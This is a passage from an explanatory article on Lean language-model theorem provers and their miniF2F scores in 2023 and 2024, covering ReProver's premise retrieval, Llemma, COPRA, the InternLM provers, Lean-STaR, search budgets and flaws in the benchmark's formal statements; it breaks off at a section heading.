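# Lean language-model provers on miniF2F in 2023 and 2024: ReProver, Llemma, InternLM and DeepSeek-Prover-V1

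## What does a miniF2F score measure, and where did scores stand before 2023?

Automated theorem proving is the search for mathematical proofs by computer. Much recent work combines a language model, which writes candidate proof steps, with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Nearly all the results below use the proof assistant Lean. The usual benchmark is miniF2F, a collection of school and olympiad problems that people have already translated into formal statements. A system's score is the share of the 244 test problems for which it finds a proof that Lean accepts.

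Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, a series of provers with published methods raised the share of miniF2F problems proved from about 26% to 54.5%. They started well below the 41.0% that Meta had reached in 2022 with a system it never released, and passed that score in May 2024. A later prover, Goedel-V2, has since surpassed all these scores. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured it at 82.0% with only 32 tries per problem.

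### A proof in Lean

A Lean user builds a proof by issuing commands called tactics. The proof state lists what remains to be proved and the hypotheses currently available. The proof assistant applies each tactic to this state, checks that the step is correct, and returns a new list of subgoals (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026, *Thinking Machines*). The proof is complete when no goals remain.

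Tactics often use premises, which are existing definitions and theorems. Most premises come from Mathlib, Lean's community library, which is also the main source of human proofs for training. Mathlib held about 27,000 human-written theorems when Lample, Lachaux and colleagues trained Meta's system on it (*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, 2022).

A miniF2F problem named mathd_numbertheory_185 shows the parts at work. A number leaves remainder 3 on division by 5, and the task is to show that twice the number leaves remainder 1. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *LLEMMA*, print this proof from their open mathematical language model, Llemma:

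```
theorem mathd_numbertheory_185 (n : ℕ) (h₀ : n % 5 = 3) :
    2 * n % 5 = 1 := by
  rw [mul_mod, h₀]
  simp only [h₀, mul_one]
```

The sign `%` stands for "remainder on division by". Before the first tactic, the state is:

```
n : ℕ
h₀ : n % 5 = 3
⊢ 2 * n % 5 = 1
```

The goal follows the `⊢` sign, and the lines above it are the hypotheses. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal with known equations. Its first premise, `mul_mod`, is a library lemma: to find the remainder of a product, one may first replace each factor by its own remainder. That turns the goal into `2 % 5 * (n % 5) % 5 = 1`. The hypothesis `h₀` then allows `rw` to put 3 in place of `n % 5`, which leaves:

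```
n : ℕ
h₀ : n % 5 = 3
⊢ 2 % 5 * 3 % 5 = 1
```

The goal no longer contains the unknown number. Twice three is six, and six leaves remainder 1, so the simplifying tactic `simp only` closes the goal and leaves the state empty. It does this by arithmetic alone, since neither fact in its brackets matches anything in the goal by then. Lean still accepts the proof because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is elegant.

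Some tactics automate much more of a proof. In *miniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) give the example of proving *ab* ≤ 1 for real numbers with *a*² + *b*² = 2. Their model's proof is a single call to `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for inequalities, with three hints stating that the squares of *a*, *b* and *a* − *b* are never negative. Without hints, `nlinarith` fails on this problem. A miniF2F score therefore measures a model and Lean's automation together, and part of the model's skill is choosing the right facts to give that automation.

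### Step provers, whole proofs and best-first search

A step prover reads the proof state and writes one tactic, Lean runs it, and the prover repeats the process from the new state. In whole-proof generation, the model reads the theorem and writes the complete proof, which Lean then accepts or rejects. For the problem above, such a model would have to write the `simp only` line without seeing the state that `rw` leaves. But it avoids repeated interaction with Lean, which Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe as computationally intensive in *DeepSeek-Prover*.

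Since several tactics may be valid at the same state, a step prover also needs a rule for choosing where to continue. The standard rule is best-first search. The program keeps a list of open states and always expands the one with the best score, where expanding means sampling a fixed number of tactics and running each in Lean. The simplest score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the tactics leading to a state:

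score = log *p*(tactic 1) + log *p*(tactic 2) + …

Here is a search on the same problem with two tactics per state. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Expansion | Goal expanded (score) | Tactic and probability | Result in Lean | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `2 * n % 5 = 1` (0) | `rw [two_mul]`, 0.5 | `(n + n) % 5 = 1` | −0.69 |
| 1 | same | `rw [mul_mod, h₀]`, 0.3 | `2 % 5 * 3 % 5 = 1` | −1.20 |
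| 2 | `(n + n) % 5 = 1` (−0.69) | `rw [add_mod]`, 0.3 | `(n % 5 + n % 5) % 5 = 1` | −1.90 |
| 2 | same | `exact h₀`, 0.2 | error | none |
| 3 | `2 % 5 * 3 % 5 = 1` (−1.20) | `simp only [h₀, mul_one]`, 0.8 | no goals left | −1.43 |

The search first follows the more likely tactic. The best continuation from there scores −1.90, worse than the −1.20 of the unexplored state, so the program goes back to that state and finishes the proof from there. A prover that always took the most likely tactic would not have gone back.

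Each further tactic lowers the sum, which puts deep proofs at a disadvantage. Lample and colleagues note that the method can jump between partial proofs and favor breadth over depth. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) replaced the sum with a learned estimate of how short the remaining proof is. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the estimated chances of proving each open subgoal in a partial proof, because the proof needs all of them. Two subgoals at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, so one hard subgoal keeps the result low even when the other is easy.

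### What the 244 problems are

Zheng and colleagues, from OpenAI and the École Polytechnique, built miniF2F to compare provers across proof assistants. The name refers to "formal-to-formal" because the system receives a formal statement and must return a formal proof, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can read the problem in English. The 488 problems are split evenly into a validation set and a test set, so each of the 244 test problems is worth 0.41 percentage points.

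Most problems in the miniF2F test set are easier than olympiad problems. The set has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 15 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 45 from the American Mathematics Competitions. Another 130 come from MATH, a dataset of competition exercises graded from level 1 to level 5; 70 of these are algebra and 60 are number theory. The remaining 34 are custom problems in algebra, number theory and induction. Geometry and combinatorics are scarce because they are hard to formalize.

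Formalization can also remove part of the task. For multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues usually wrote only the correct answer into the statement. When the original problem says "find all", the formal version usually gives the answer and leaves only the proof, which they concede is sometimes much easier.

A baseline without a language model, which tried a fixed list of tactics in order of priority, proved 18.0% of the test set. GPT-f, OpenAI's language-model prover, proved about half of the MATH algebra problems but under 30% of the whole set, so most of the problems it proved were exercises. Its proofs averaged 2.5 tactics.

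### Attempts and budgets

Scores usually come with a label such as pass@8. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that a system proves in at least one of *k* attempts. OpenAI's teams ran more than *k* attempts and averaged, to reduce the effect of luck. Suppose 4 of 32 searches on one problem succeed. The problem then adds 4/32, or 0.125, to the pass@1 count. For pass@8 the relevant number is the chance that 8 searches drawn from the 32 include a successful one:

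1 − C(28, 8) / C(32, 8) ≈ 0.70

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A prover that succeeds on a problem one time in eight thus gets most of the credit at eight attempts.

An attempt is one generated proof for a whole-proof prover, but an entire search for a step prover. Papers describe a step prover's search budget with products such as 64 × 8 × 512. *REAL-Prover* (2025) defines the factors, in order, as the number of passes (separate searches), the number of tactics per expanded state, and the maximum number of expansions per pass. Each search may therefore try up to 8 × 512 = 4,096 tactics, and all 64 together up to 262,144.

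Pass@64 therefore means something very different for such a system than for one that writes 64 whole proofs. At 2.5 tactics per proof, the 4,096 tactics of one search would make up about 1,600 proofs. This conversion is crude because a search gets feedback from Lean and stops once it succeeds, and because harder problems need longer proofs. Polu and colleagues found that bigger models did better per attempt, but that a smaller model with more attempts often did better for the same amount of computation. They estimated that one search with their 774-million-parameter model took about 0.1 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, 64 searches on each of the 244 problems would take about 65 days on a single A100.

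Authors also write budgets in different ways. Azerbayev and colleagues give Llemma's budget as 1 × 32, meaning one attempt with 32 tactics per state, with a ten-minute limit. Xin and colleagues list the same result under 1 × 3200. HyperTree Proof Search's budget appears as 64 × 5000, which covers attempts and expansions but not the number of tactics per expansion. Lample and colleagues drew that number at random for each search from 8, 16, 32 and 48, an average of 26. One attempt could therefore try roughly 130,000 tactics, about 32 times as many as an OpenAI attempt.

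### The scores reached in Lean 3

Three language-model systems set the marks that the provers of 2023 inherited. All used Lean 3, the version then current.

| System | Attempts | Tactics per state | Expansions per attempt | miniF2F-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tactic list, no language model | 1 | 17 | 128 | 18.0% |
| GPT-f with proof artifact co-training | 1 / 8 | 16 | 128 | 24.6% / 29.2% |
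| OpenAI curriculum learning | 1 / 8 / 64 | 8 | 512 | 29.6% / 34.5% / 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 64 | 8 to 48 | 5,000 | 41.0% |

Proof artifact co-training, a 2021 method, adds training tasks extracted from the low-level records of Lean proofs. The table uses the budget that Zheng and colleagues report for their own run. Xin and colleagues list 8 × 512 beside the same scores, which makes the budget look twice as large.

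The two later systems were also trained on proofs they had found. OpenAI used expert iteration, in which the model attempts a set of statements, Lean filters out the failures, the team retrains the model on the accepted proofs, and the cycle repeats. Meta's version, online training, ran this loop continuously and every five minutes sent updated models to the machines searching for proofs.

In this kind of learning, the model practices on statements and doesn't need human proofs of them. Polu and colleagues supplied the statements of Mathlib theorems, along with 5,600 machine-generated inequalities and 327 exercises that they formalized by hand. Their score at 64 attempts rose from 33.6% to 36.6% over the full procedure, a gain of about seven problems. The procedure used about 2,000 A100-days of computing.

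Online training raised the score of Meta's model from 35.3% to 41.0%. This training used the statements of miniF2F's validation set, but that made little difference, since a version trained on OpenAI's exercises reached 40.6%, one problem fewer. The same work also reports 58.6%, a cumulative score on the validation set. It counts every problem that the system proved at any time during training, so it has no fixed budget and is not comparable with a pass@64 result.

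### Why the numbers do not line up exactly

The provers of 2023 and 2024 mostly used Lean 4, which is incompatible with Lean 3. Lean 3 proofs have to be changed to run in Lean 4, and the library and automatic tactics also differ. Xin and colleagues tested on a Lean 4 copy of miniF2F from the LeanDojo project, but their table compares the result with Meta's 41.0% from Lean 3. Copies of the benchmark also diverge over time. Zheng and colleagues froze the list of problems in version 1 but allowed corrections, and asked researchers to name the version they used. Lample and colleagues did so, and also kept to fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib.

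Scores from other proof assistants are even less comparable. With the same method and search budget, GPT-f proved 24.6% of the test set in Lean but 1.3% in Metamath, which has no high-level tactics. In Isabelle, by contrast, Azerbayev and colleagues report that the built-in automation, Sledgehammer, proves 20.5% of the test problems without a language model.

Some of the statements are also wrong. Lample and colleagues found that their system had proved a flawed version of a problem from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad. The statement subtracts natural numbers, which in Lean gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. This changed the meaning of one hypothesis and made the problem easier, and the proof fails on the corrected statement.

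Ospanov and colleagues checked the whole benchmark by hand and corrected more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test set, so the highest possible score on that copy was 94.7%. One of the sixteen involves the cube root of a number *r*. When *r* is negative, Mathlib's power function returns half the cube root of −*r*, which is positive, so some negative *r* satisfies the hypothesis but not the conclusion.

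Many more statements were too easy. Ospanov and colleagues class 40 test-set problems as simplified and 45 as excessively simplified, together more than a third of the set. Some omit part of the question, add helpful assumptions, or restrict variables to non-negative numbers. For example, one original problem is to find *x* when √(*x* + √(*x* + √(*x* + …))) = 9. The answer is 72, but the Lean statement requires only a proof that 9 = √(*x* + 9).

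They then retested five later whole-proof systems with 32 proof attempts per problem. The table gives scores on the original test set, on a corrected set that still supplies the answers, and on a harder set that restores the competition wording. The last column shows how many of the 45 oversimplified problems each system proved before and after the first correction.

| Prover | Original | Corrected | Competition wording | Of the 45 |
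|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% | 21 → 10 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 33 → 13 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 33 → 24 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 37 → 27 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% | 42 → 36 |

Every system lost between 5 and 10 points on the corrected set, even though each could now prove at least four of the 13 formerly impossible problems. Their order stayed the same, which suggests that the faults distort scores more than rankings. The gaps between systems are less reliable than their order. Goedel-Prover-SFT led DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL by 12 problems on the excessively simplified group, but by only 3 once those statements were repaired. Of the systems in the table, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL is the most closely related to the provers of early 2024, so its nine-point loss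 is the best available guide to how much the faulty statements raised their scores.

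## What did premise retrieval and mathematical pretraining achieve in 2023?

Nobody outside OpenAI and Meta could rerun the provers that had set the Lean 3 records. In June 2023, a group from Caltech, NVIDIA and other institutions released ReProver, a prover that anybody could run, along with its data and the LeanDojo toolkit (Yang, Swope and colleagues, *LeanDojo*, 2023). Before writing a tactic, ReProver looks up premises in Mathlib that may be useful. Four months later, Azerbayev and colleagues released Llemma, a coding model that they had trained further on a large body of mathematics. Each system proved about 26% of the miniF2F test set with one search per problem, whereas Meta's prover had reached 41.0% with 64 searches per problem.

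### LeanDojo

LeanDojo extracts training data from Lean projects. The source code of a proof lists the tactics but not the proof states between them, which Lean computes only when it runs the proof. LeanDojo records the state before and after each tactic, the imports between files, and the full name and location of each premise. People usually write a short name such as `mod_self` and let Lean resolve it to `nat.mod_self`, so Yang and colleagues modified Lean to log the full name. They used the modified copy only to extract data, so it could not affect the checking of new proofs.

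LeanDojo also lets a program run tactics through two commands. `initialize(theorem)` returns the first proof state. `run_tac(state, tactic)` applies a tactic to a given state and returns either the next state or an error. Since the program chooses which state to apply each tactic to, it can run a best-first search.

LeanDojo rejected 1.4% of correct human proofs, while lean-gym, a similar earlier tool from OpenAI, rejected 21.1% of the same proofs because it mishandled namespaces. Namespaces group related names in Lean. Inside the namespace `buffer`, Lean takes the short name `read` to mean `buffer.read`. The older tool only opened the namespace, which makes its names available without giving them priority, so Lean could choose `monad_reader.read` instead and report an error. LeanDojo inserts its code into the original file where the proof belongs, so names keep their intended meaning. Both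 rates are for existing human proofs, so they don't show how many miniF2F proofs OpenAI's provers lost to this fault.

Yang and colleagues could not test ReProver against the older provers under equal conditions, because those provers' code and pretraining data were private and their teams had used a version of Mathlib that LeanDojo doesn't support. ReProver was public, so another team was able to switch off its retrieval and measure the difference on miniF2F.

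### How ReProver finds premises

A prover given only the proof state has to rely on lemma names memorized in training. This fails when a proof needs a lemma that was never used in the training data, and Mathlib is far too large to include in the model's input. ReProver therefore uses a retriever to select premises and a generator to write tactics.

The retriever uses a neural network to turn the proof state into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same for every premise. It then ranks the premises by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

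cos(*s*, *p*) = *f*(*s*) · *f*(*p*) / (‖*f*(*s*)‖ ‖*f*(*p*)‖)

Here *f*(*s*) is the vector for state *s*, and *f*(*p*) is the vector for premise *p*. The program can compute the premise vectors in advance, so it runs the network only once for each new state.

A Lean proof can use only premises from imported files or from earlier in its own file. LeanDojo identifies these premises for each theorem, which cuts the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160.

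To train the retriever, Yang and colleagues took eight proof states at a time. For each state they sampled one premise that the human tactic had used and three others as negative examples. That makes 32 premises, and the training compares every state with all of them:

loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ (*l*ᵢⱼ − cos(*s*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ))²

The label *l*ᵢⱼ is 1 if premise *j* is correct for state *i*, and 0 otherwise. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 adds (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to the loss if the premise is correct, and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it is not. Training reduces the total loss by moving states closer to their correct premises and away from the rest.

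In early experiments all the negative examples were random, and the retriever often picked the right file but the wrong premise. Yang and colleagues then took one of the three negatives from the same file as the correct premise. With these in-file negatives, the retriever's top ten results included 38.4% of the premises used in the human proofs, up from 33.1%. BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared words, reached 17.2%.

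The generator is a 299-million-parameter version of ByT5, a Google language model that processes text byte by byte and so handles Lean's many symbols well. ReProver adds the 100 top-ranked premises to the proof state and cuts the result at 2,300 tokens, which leaves room for only 10 to 15 premises. Given the 38.4% figure, most of the premises a human would have used probably never reach the generator, though it can still write a premise name it learned in training.

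For each state, the generator proposes 64 tactics, and best-first search ranks the resulting states by summed log-probability. Yang and colleagues trained the system for five days on one A100, using only human proofs and no expert iteration.

### Retrieval on Mathlib

The main test used LeanDojo Benchmark, which contains 98,734 theorems from Mathlib, with 2,000 set aside for testing. Choosing test theorems at random makes the task too easy, because Mathlib often has runs of near-identical lemmas. For example, two neighboring facts about quaternions have exactly the same proof, so a model that has seen one can copy its proof for the other. Yang and colleagues therefore made a second split, in which every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses.

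| Method | Random split | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic based on fixed heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, asked for 35 tactics per state | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval raised ReProver's score by 3.6 percentage points on the random split (72 theorems) and 3.1 points on the harder split (62 theorems). In Lean 4, the gains were 4.1 and 3.7 points. These gains were consistent but small compared with the effect of moving to the harder split, which roughly halved ReProver's score. Even without retrieval, ReProver proved 23.2% of the theorems in the harder split, whose human proofs use unseen premises. Some of these theorems may have other proofs that don't need those premises.

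### Retrieval on miniF2F

Yang and colleagues report that ReProver proved 26.5% of miniF2F problems in Lean 3, with one search of up to ten minutes per problem. They compare this with 25.9% for OpenAI's model before expert iteration. They did not run ReProver without retrieval on this benchmark.

*A Language-Agent Approach to Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Wen and Chaudhuri, 2023) reports that ReProver proved 61 problems with retrieval and 54 without it, which suggests a gain of seven. But the two runs seem to have used different hardware. The run without retrieval averaged 351 model suggestions per problem and the run with retrieval averaged 1,015, although both had ten minutes. A separate table of running times explains the gap, because the figures for the run without retrieval match a test on an ordinary processor (CPU), while the run with retrieval used a graphics processor (GPU).

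The same table includes a GPU run without retrieval, but gives only its average times: 267.94 seconds for a success, 601.35 for a failure and 520.74 overall. These are enough to recover the share of problems proved, *p*:

520.74 = 267.94*p* + 601.35(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 0.2418

That is 59 of the 244 problems. The same calculation gives 54 and 61 for the other two runs, which match the published counts. So on equal hardware, the prover solved two more problems with retrieval, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

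Retrieval may have helped so little because many miniF2F proofs need only a strong automatic tactic and perhaps one basic fact. ReProver proved that the last digit of 2²⁰¹⁰ is 4 with the single line `norm_num [pow_succ]`, which combines a calculation tactic with an elementary rule for powers. A model can easily memorize such a common lemma.

Retrieval helped more clearly on ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks. ReProver proved 48 of the benchmark's 349 theorems, including three that the version without retrieval could not prove. One of the three is that the product of all nonzero elements of a finite field is −1. ReProver's proof just cites a Mathlib lemma for the same fact, `finite_field.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one`.

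The run by Thakur and colleagues is also the likely source of the 25.0% that later tables list for ReProver. Their own table gives 24.9%, but 61 of 244 problems is exactly 25%. Yang and colleagues give no count for the original 26.5%, which matches no whole number of problems, since 64 would be 26.2% and 65 would be 26.6%. The gap of three or four problems between the two reports is not surprising, because a score under a ten-minute limit depends partly on hardware speed. Moving from CPU to GPU added five solved problems.

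### GPT-4 with feedback from Lean

Thakur and colleagues ran ReProver as a baseline for their own system, COPRA, which uses GPT-4 without further training. When they had GPT-4-turbo write one complete proof per problem, it proved 29 of the 244. COPRA instead asks GPT-4 for one tactic at a time. Each prompt contains the current state, the steps so far, the result of the last tactic with any error message, and the tactics that have already failed at this state. If the new goals are at least as hard as earlier ones, COPRA rejects the tactic, which prevents loops. It follows one line of proof until it gets stuck and then backtracks.

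With at most 60 queries per problem, COPRA proved 60 problems. It proved five more when it could search Mathlib with BM25 after a failed attempt. Backtracking made little difference on miniF2F, since COPRA still proved 64 of those 65 problems without it. Some of the improvement over the single proofs must come from the larger number of queries, and the experiments don't separate this from the effect of Lean's error messages.

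COPRA's successful proofs took an average of 4 queries and 70 seconds, compared with 123 suggestions and 301 seconds for ReProver. Some of the answers might have been in GPT-4's training data, but only 80 of the test problems had a published Lean proof. COPRA combined with the single proofs solved 67 problems, and 21 of its proofs matched published ones. Seventeen of those 21 were a single call to an automatic tactic, which a prover could easily find on its own.

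### Llemma

ReProver is a small model trained for one task, while Llemma is a larger model trained on mathematics more broadly. Azerbayev and colleagues made Llemma by further training the 7 and 34 billion parameter versions of Code Llama, Meta's open coding model, on Proof-Pile-2. This collection has 55 billion tokens: 29 billion from scientific papers, 15 billion from mathematical web pages and 11 billion from code. The code includes more than 1.5 billion tokens of formal mathematics, with proof states from Lean and Isabelle. Lean accounts for 286 million tokens, about half a percent of the collection.

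Llemma proves theorems from a prompt that contains three examples of a Lean state with a suitable next tactic, followed by the current state. Azerbayev and colleagues did not fine-tune it as a prover. EleutherAI, the open research group that announced the release, called it the first open base model to prove theorems from examples in the prompt. However, Llemma had already seen pairs of states and next tactics from Mathlib in its training data, Proof-Pile-2. The data excluded the miniF2F repository.

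Azerbayev and colleagues tested the Llemma models on a Lean 4 version of miniF2F, using LeanDojo to run the tactics. Each search generated 32 tactics per state and stopped after at most 100 expansions, which is why Xin and colleagues list its budget as 1 × 3200.

| System | Lean | Limits per problem | Problems proved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver, original report | 3 | 64 tactics per state, 10 minutes | not given | 26.5% |
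| ReProver, run by Thakur and colleagues | 3 | 64 tactics per state, 10 minutes | 61 | 25.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, whole proof | 3 | 1 query | 29 | 11.9% |
| COPRA with lemma search | 3 | 60 queries, 10 minutes | 65 | 26.6% |
| Code Llama 7B | 4 | 32 tactics per state, 10 minutes | 50 | 20.49% |
| Code Llama 34B | 4 | 32 tactics per state, 10 minutes | 54 | 22.13% |
| Llemma 7B | 4 | 32 tactics per state, 10 minutes | 64 | 26.23% |
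| Llemma 34B | 4 | 32 tactics per state, 10 minutes | 63 | 25.82% |

The comparison with Code Llama is the most informative in the table, because the search and the version of Lean stay the same. In these tests, the training data mattered more than the size of the model. Further training on mathematics added 14 solved problems at 7 billion parameters and 9 at 34 billion. The larger Code Llama solved only 4 more problems than the smaller one, and the larger Llemma solved one fewer than the smaller.

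A larger model may still help with proving theorems. The smaller Llemma trained on 200 billion tokens, going through much of the collection several times, while the larger one trained on 50 billion. The larger model also runs more slowly, so it probably explored fewer states in ten minutes. When Llemma answered MATH problems in ordinary language, without Lean or a search, the larger model scored 25.0% and the smaller one 18.0%.

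The results also don't show whether the gain came from the general mathematics in Proof-Pile-2 or from its small share of Lean data. Azerbayev and colleagues compared mixtures of papers, web pages and code, but judged them by how well the resulting models predicted MATH text, not by how many theorems the models proved.

Llemma's and ReProver's scores of about 26% are not directly comparable, because their tests differed in Lean version and number of tactics per state. Llemma 7B took about 23,000 A100-hours to train, nearly 200 times as many as ReProver's 120, although it can also answer questions in English and write programs. EleutherAI's announcement put Llemma ahead of GPT-4-based methods based on an early COPRA score of 23.4%, but the later COPRA result in the table removes that lead.

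### LeanDojo and retrieval since 2023

EleutherAI expected specialized models like Llemma to become outdated quickly, and released the data and code so that others could apply the same training to stronger ones. LeanDojo now also supports training other models. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that extracts data from a Lean project, fine-tunes a language model on it and uses that model to search for missing proofs. The library accepts any model from Hugging Face and supports reinforcement learning and whole-proof generation as well as step-by-step search. A separate tool, Pantograph, now runs the tactics and the search.

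This library still includes ReProver's retriever as part of LeanAgent, which trains it on one project after another, from easier to harder. The standard method for newer models doesn't use retrieval. Hsiang and colleagues fine-tune them to predict a tactic from the proof state alone. One of their examples fine-tunes DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which is more than 20 times the size of ReProver's generator.

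Retrieval has also become a search tool that researchers can attach to an existing prover. *Lean Finder* (2025) describes a Mathlib search engine that uses a theorem's initial state to look up six to ten statements, then passes them to a model that writes whole proofs. The gains on miniF2F and ProofNet were again small but consistent. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists library search and repeated correction of failed proofs among the core features that leading provers share.

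Better retrieval can still measurably help a strong general model. In *LeanSearch v2* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a proof, receives Lean's error messages and retrieved premises, and tries again for up to eight rounds. The experiment changed only the retriever, and the retrievers that found better premises also led to more finished proofs. Search engines consulted only after a failed attempt did better than no retrieval, but worse than retrievers that received the full theorem at the start.

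## How did the InternLM provers and Lean-STaR raise step-by-step proving from 30% to 54.5%?

Llemma had shown that further training on mathematics makes a coding model better at proving theorems. In January 2024, the InternLM team at Shanghai AI Laboratory released InternLM2-Math, which it built by giving its own general-purpose models the same kind of training. InternLM2-Math proved 30.3% of the miniF2F test set, and by July, step provers built on it and its successor had reached 54.5%. Most of the gain came from training data, including a large amount that the team kept private. Model size was not the cause, since the best model at each stage had about 7 billion parameters.

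### InternLM2-Math

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *InternLM-Math* that the training data contained 31.2 billion distinct tokens. About 26 billion came from mathematical web pages and another 4 billion from AlgebraicStack, the code part of Llemma's collection, which contains Lean proofs. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on most of this text four times, for a total of 125 billion tokens.

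The team then tested the model on Llemma's test, where it proved 74 problems without any tuning as a prover, ten more than the smaller Llemma model. The general model it started from had proved 54, so mathematical training added 20. For the 20-billion-parameter model, mathematical training added only 10, perhaps partly because the team stopped it at 80 billion tokens.

Ying and colleagues did not check AlgebraicStack for miniF2F solutions. The comparison with Llemma is still fair because Llemma had trained on the same source. Of the 74 proofs, 25 did not appear in the official miniF2F repository.

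### InternLM2-Math-Plus

The team released the successor, InternLM2-Math-Plus, in four sizes in May 2024. The 7-billion-parameter version proved 32 more problems than its predecessor. It also beat Meta's score of 41.0%, using one search per problem compared with Meta's 64.

| Parameters | General model | InternLM2-Math | Plus | Plus on MATH, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | – | – | 38.9% (95) | 37.0% |
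| 7 billion | 22.1% (54) | 30.3% (74) | 43.4% (106) | 53.0% |
| 20 billion | 25.4% (62) | 29.5% (72) | 42.6% (104) | 53.8% |
| 8 × 22 billion | – | – | 37.3% (91) | 58.1% |

The numbers in brackets are problems proved in miniF2F-test.

The length of these searches is unclear. InternLM states on the model card that it used the same test setting as Llemma, which allowed 100 expansions. Wu (2024), one of the developers, confirmed in the forum thread *InternLM-Math-Plus* that the 43.4% comes from one tree search with 32 tactics per state, but did not give the number of expansions. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,000 expansions for the same score, and 50 for Llemma and InternLM2-Math. Lin, Sun and colleagues got 42.6% when they repeated the test with 1,000 expansions.

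It is unclear from the published accounts which figure is right, but another test shows that the length of the search cannot explain most of the improvement. Lin and colleagues also ran both 7-billion-parameter models with the same budget of 32 attempts, each of up to 50 tactics. InternLM2-Math proved 28.7% of the problems and Plus proved 40.9%, a difference of 30 problems.

InternLM describes its formal training data only in outline, so it is harder to establish what changed there. The team trained the Plus model on 200 billion tokens of formal and informal mathematics, up from 125 billion. The fine-tuning data for the earlier chat models had been in Lean 3, and the team planned to move it to Lean 4. Fine-tuning may account for part of the gain, since InternLM lists the Plus models as chat models, while the 30.3% came from a base model that had only been pretrained.

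Nothing published shows that the new data for Plus included an early version of Lean Workbook, the team's collection of machine-translated competition problems. The team released Lean Workbook two weeks after Plus and started its translation model from the 20-billion-parameter Plus (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Lean Workbook*), so Plus helped to produce the finished dataset.

Larger models did not prove more theorems. The largest Plus model proved fewer than the smallest, although it was the best of the four at MATH problems in ordinary language. InternLM built it on Mixtral, a model from another company, so it differs from the others in more than size. The 7- and 20-billion-parameter models are easier to compare. The larger one proved eight more problems than the smaller before mathematical training and two fewer afterwards.

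One possible reason is that formal proofs were scarce in the training data, so the larger model had little more to learn from them. Another is the ten-minute limit in Llemma's test, which favors faster models. InternLM published no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

### Lean-STaR

A Lean proof records the tactics but not the reasons for choosing them. Lean-STaR, from Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua universities, trains a step prover to write a short thought in English before each tactic.

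Mathlib contains no such thoughts, and GPT-4 did not reason its way to the right tactics reliably when given only the proof state. Lin and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4 both the state and the tactic that a human had used, and asked for the reasoning that might have come first. The reasoning had to start from the goal, take about two sentences, and avoid naming the tactic or its lemmas. For example, one state and its tactic were:

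```
⊢ ¬(n ≠ 0 ∧ a ≠ 0) ↔ n = 0 ∨ a = 0
simp only [not_and_or, ne_eq, not_not]
```

GPT-4's thought was that if two statements are not both true, at least one is false, so the proof can use standard logical equivalences. A model trained on such examples receives only the state and writes the thought and the tactic itself. Lean checks the tactic but not the thought. In one proof, the thought contained an arithmetic error, but the proof still succeeded because `nlinarith` did the calculation.

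The next stage is expert iteration on Mathlib theorems, with the thoughts included in the training data. For the Plus model, Lin and colleagues used 140,000 thoughts from GPT-4o and about 60,000 further steps from the model's own proofs.

#### Why best-first search failed

With thoughts, the probability of a tactic *a* in state *s* becomes a sum over every thought *t* that the model might write first:

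*p*(*a* | *s*) = Σₜ *p*(*a* | *t*, *s*) *p*(*t* | *s*)

Here *p*(*t* | *s*) is the probability that the model writes thought *t*, and *p*(*a* | *t*, *s*) is the probability that it then chooses tactic *a*. There are far too many possible thoughts for a search to compute this sum, so it uses only the thoughts the model sampled.

This can mislead a search. Suppose three differently worded thoughts each have a probability of 0.2, and each leads to tactic A with probability 0.9. A fourth thought has a probability of 0.4 and leads to tactic B with probability 0.9. Tactic A is more likely overall, at 3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B. But a single sample that ends in A scores only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, while one that ends in B scores 0.36. The search would rank B first only because the reason for A can be worded in more ways.

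The actual program averaged log-probabilities over the generated tokens, and Lin and colleagues suspect that this average is a poor measure of quality when the text includes a thought. In their tests on the older InternLM2-Math, the thought-trained model proved at most 27.0% of problems with best-first search, compared with 32.8% with parallel sampling. For a model that wrote only tactics, best-first search was slightly better, at 30.7% against 29.5%.

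Parallel sampling starts 32 separate attempts at each theorem and doesn't rank states. At each step of an attempt, the model writes one thought and one tactic. If Lean accepts the tactic, the attempt moves to the new state. If not, the model tries again from the same state. An attempt never goes back to an earlier state, and it ends after 50 generated tactics.

#### What the thoughts added

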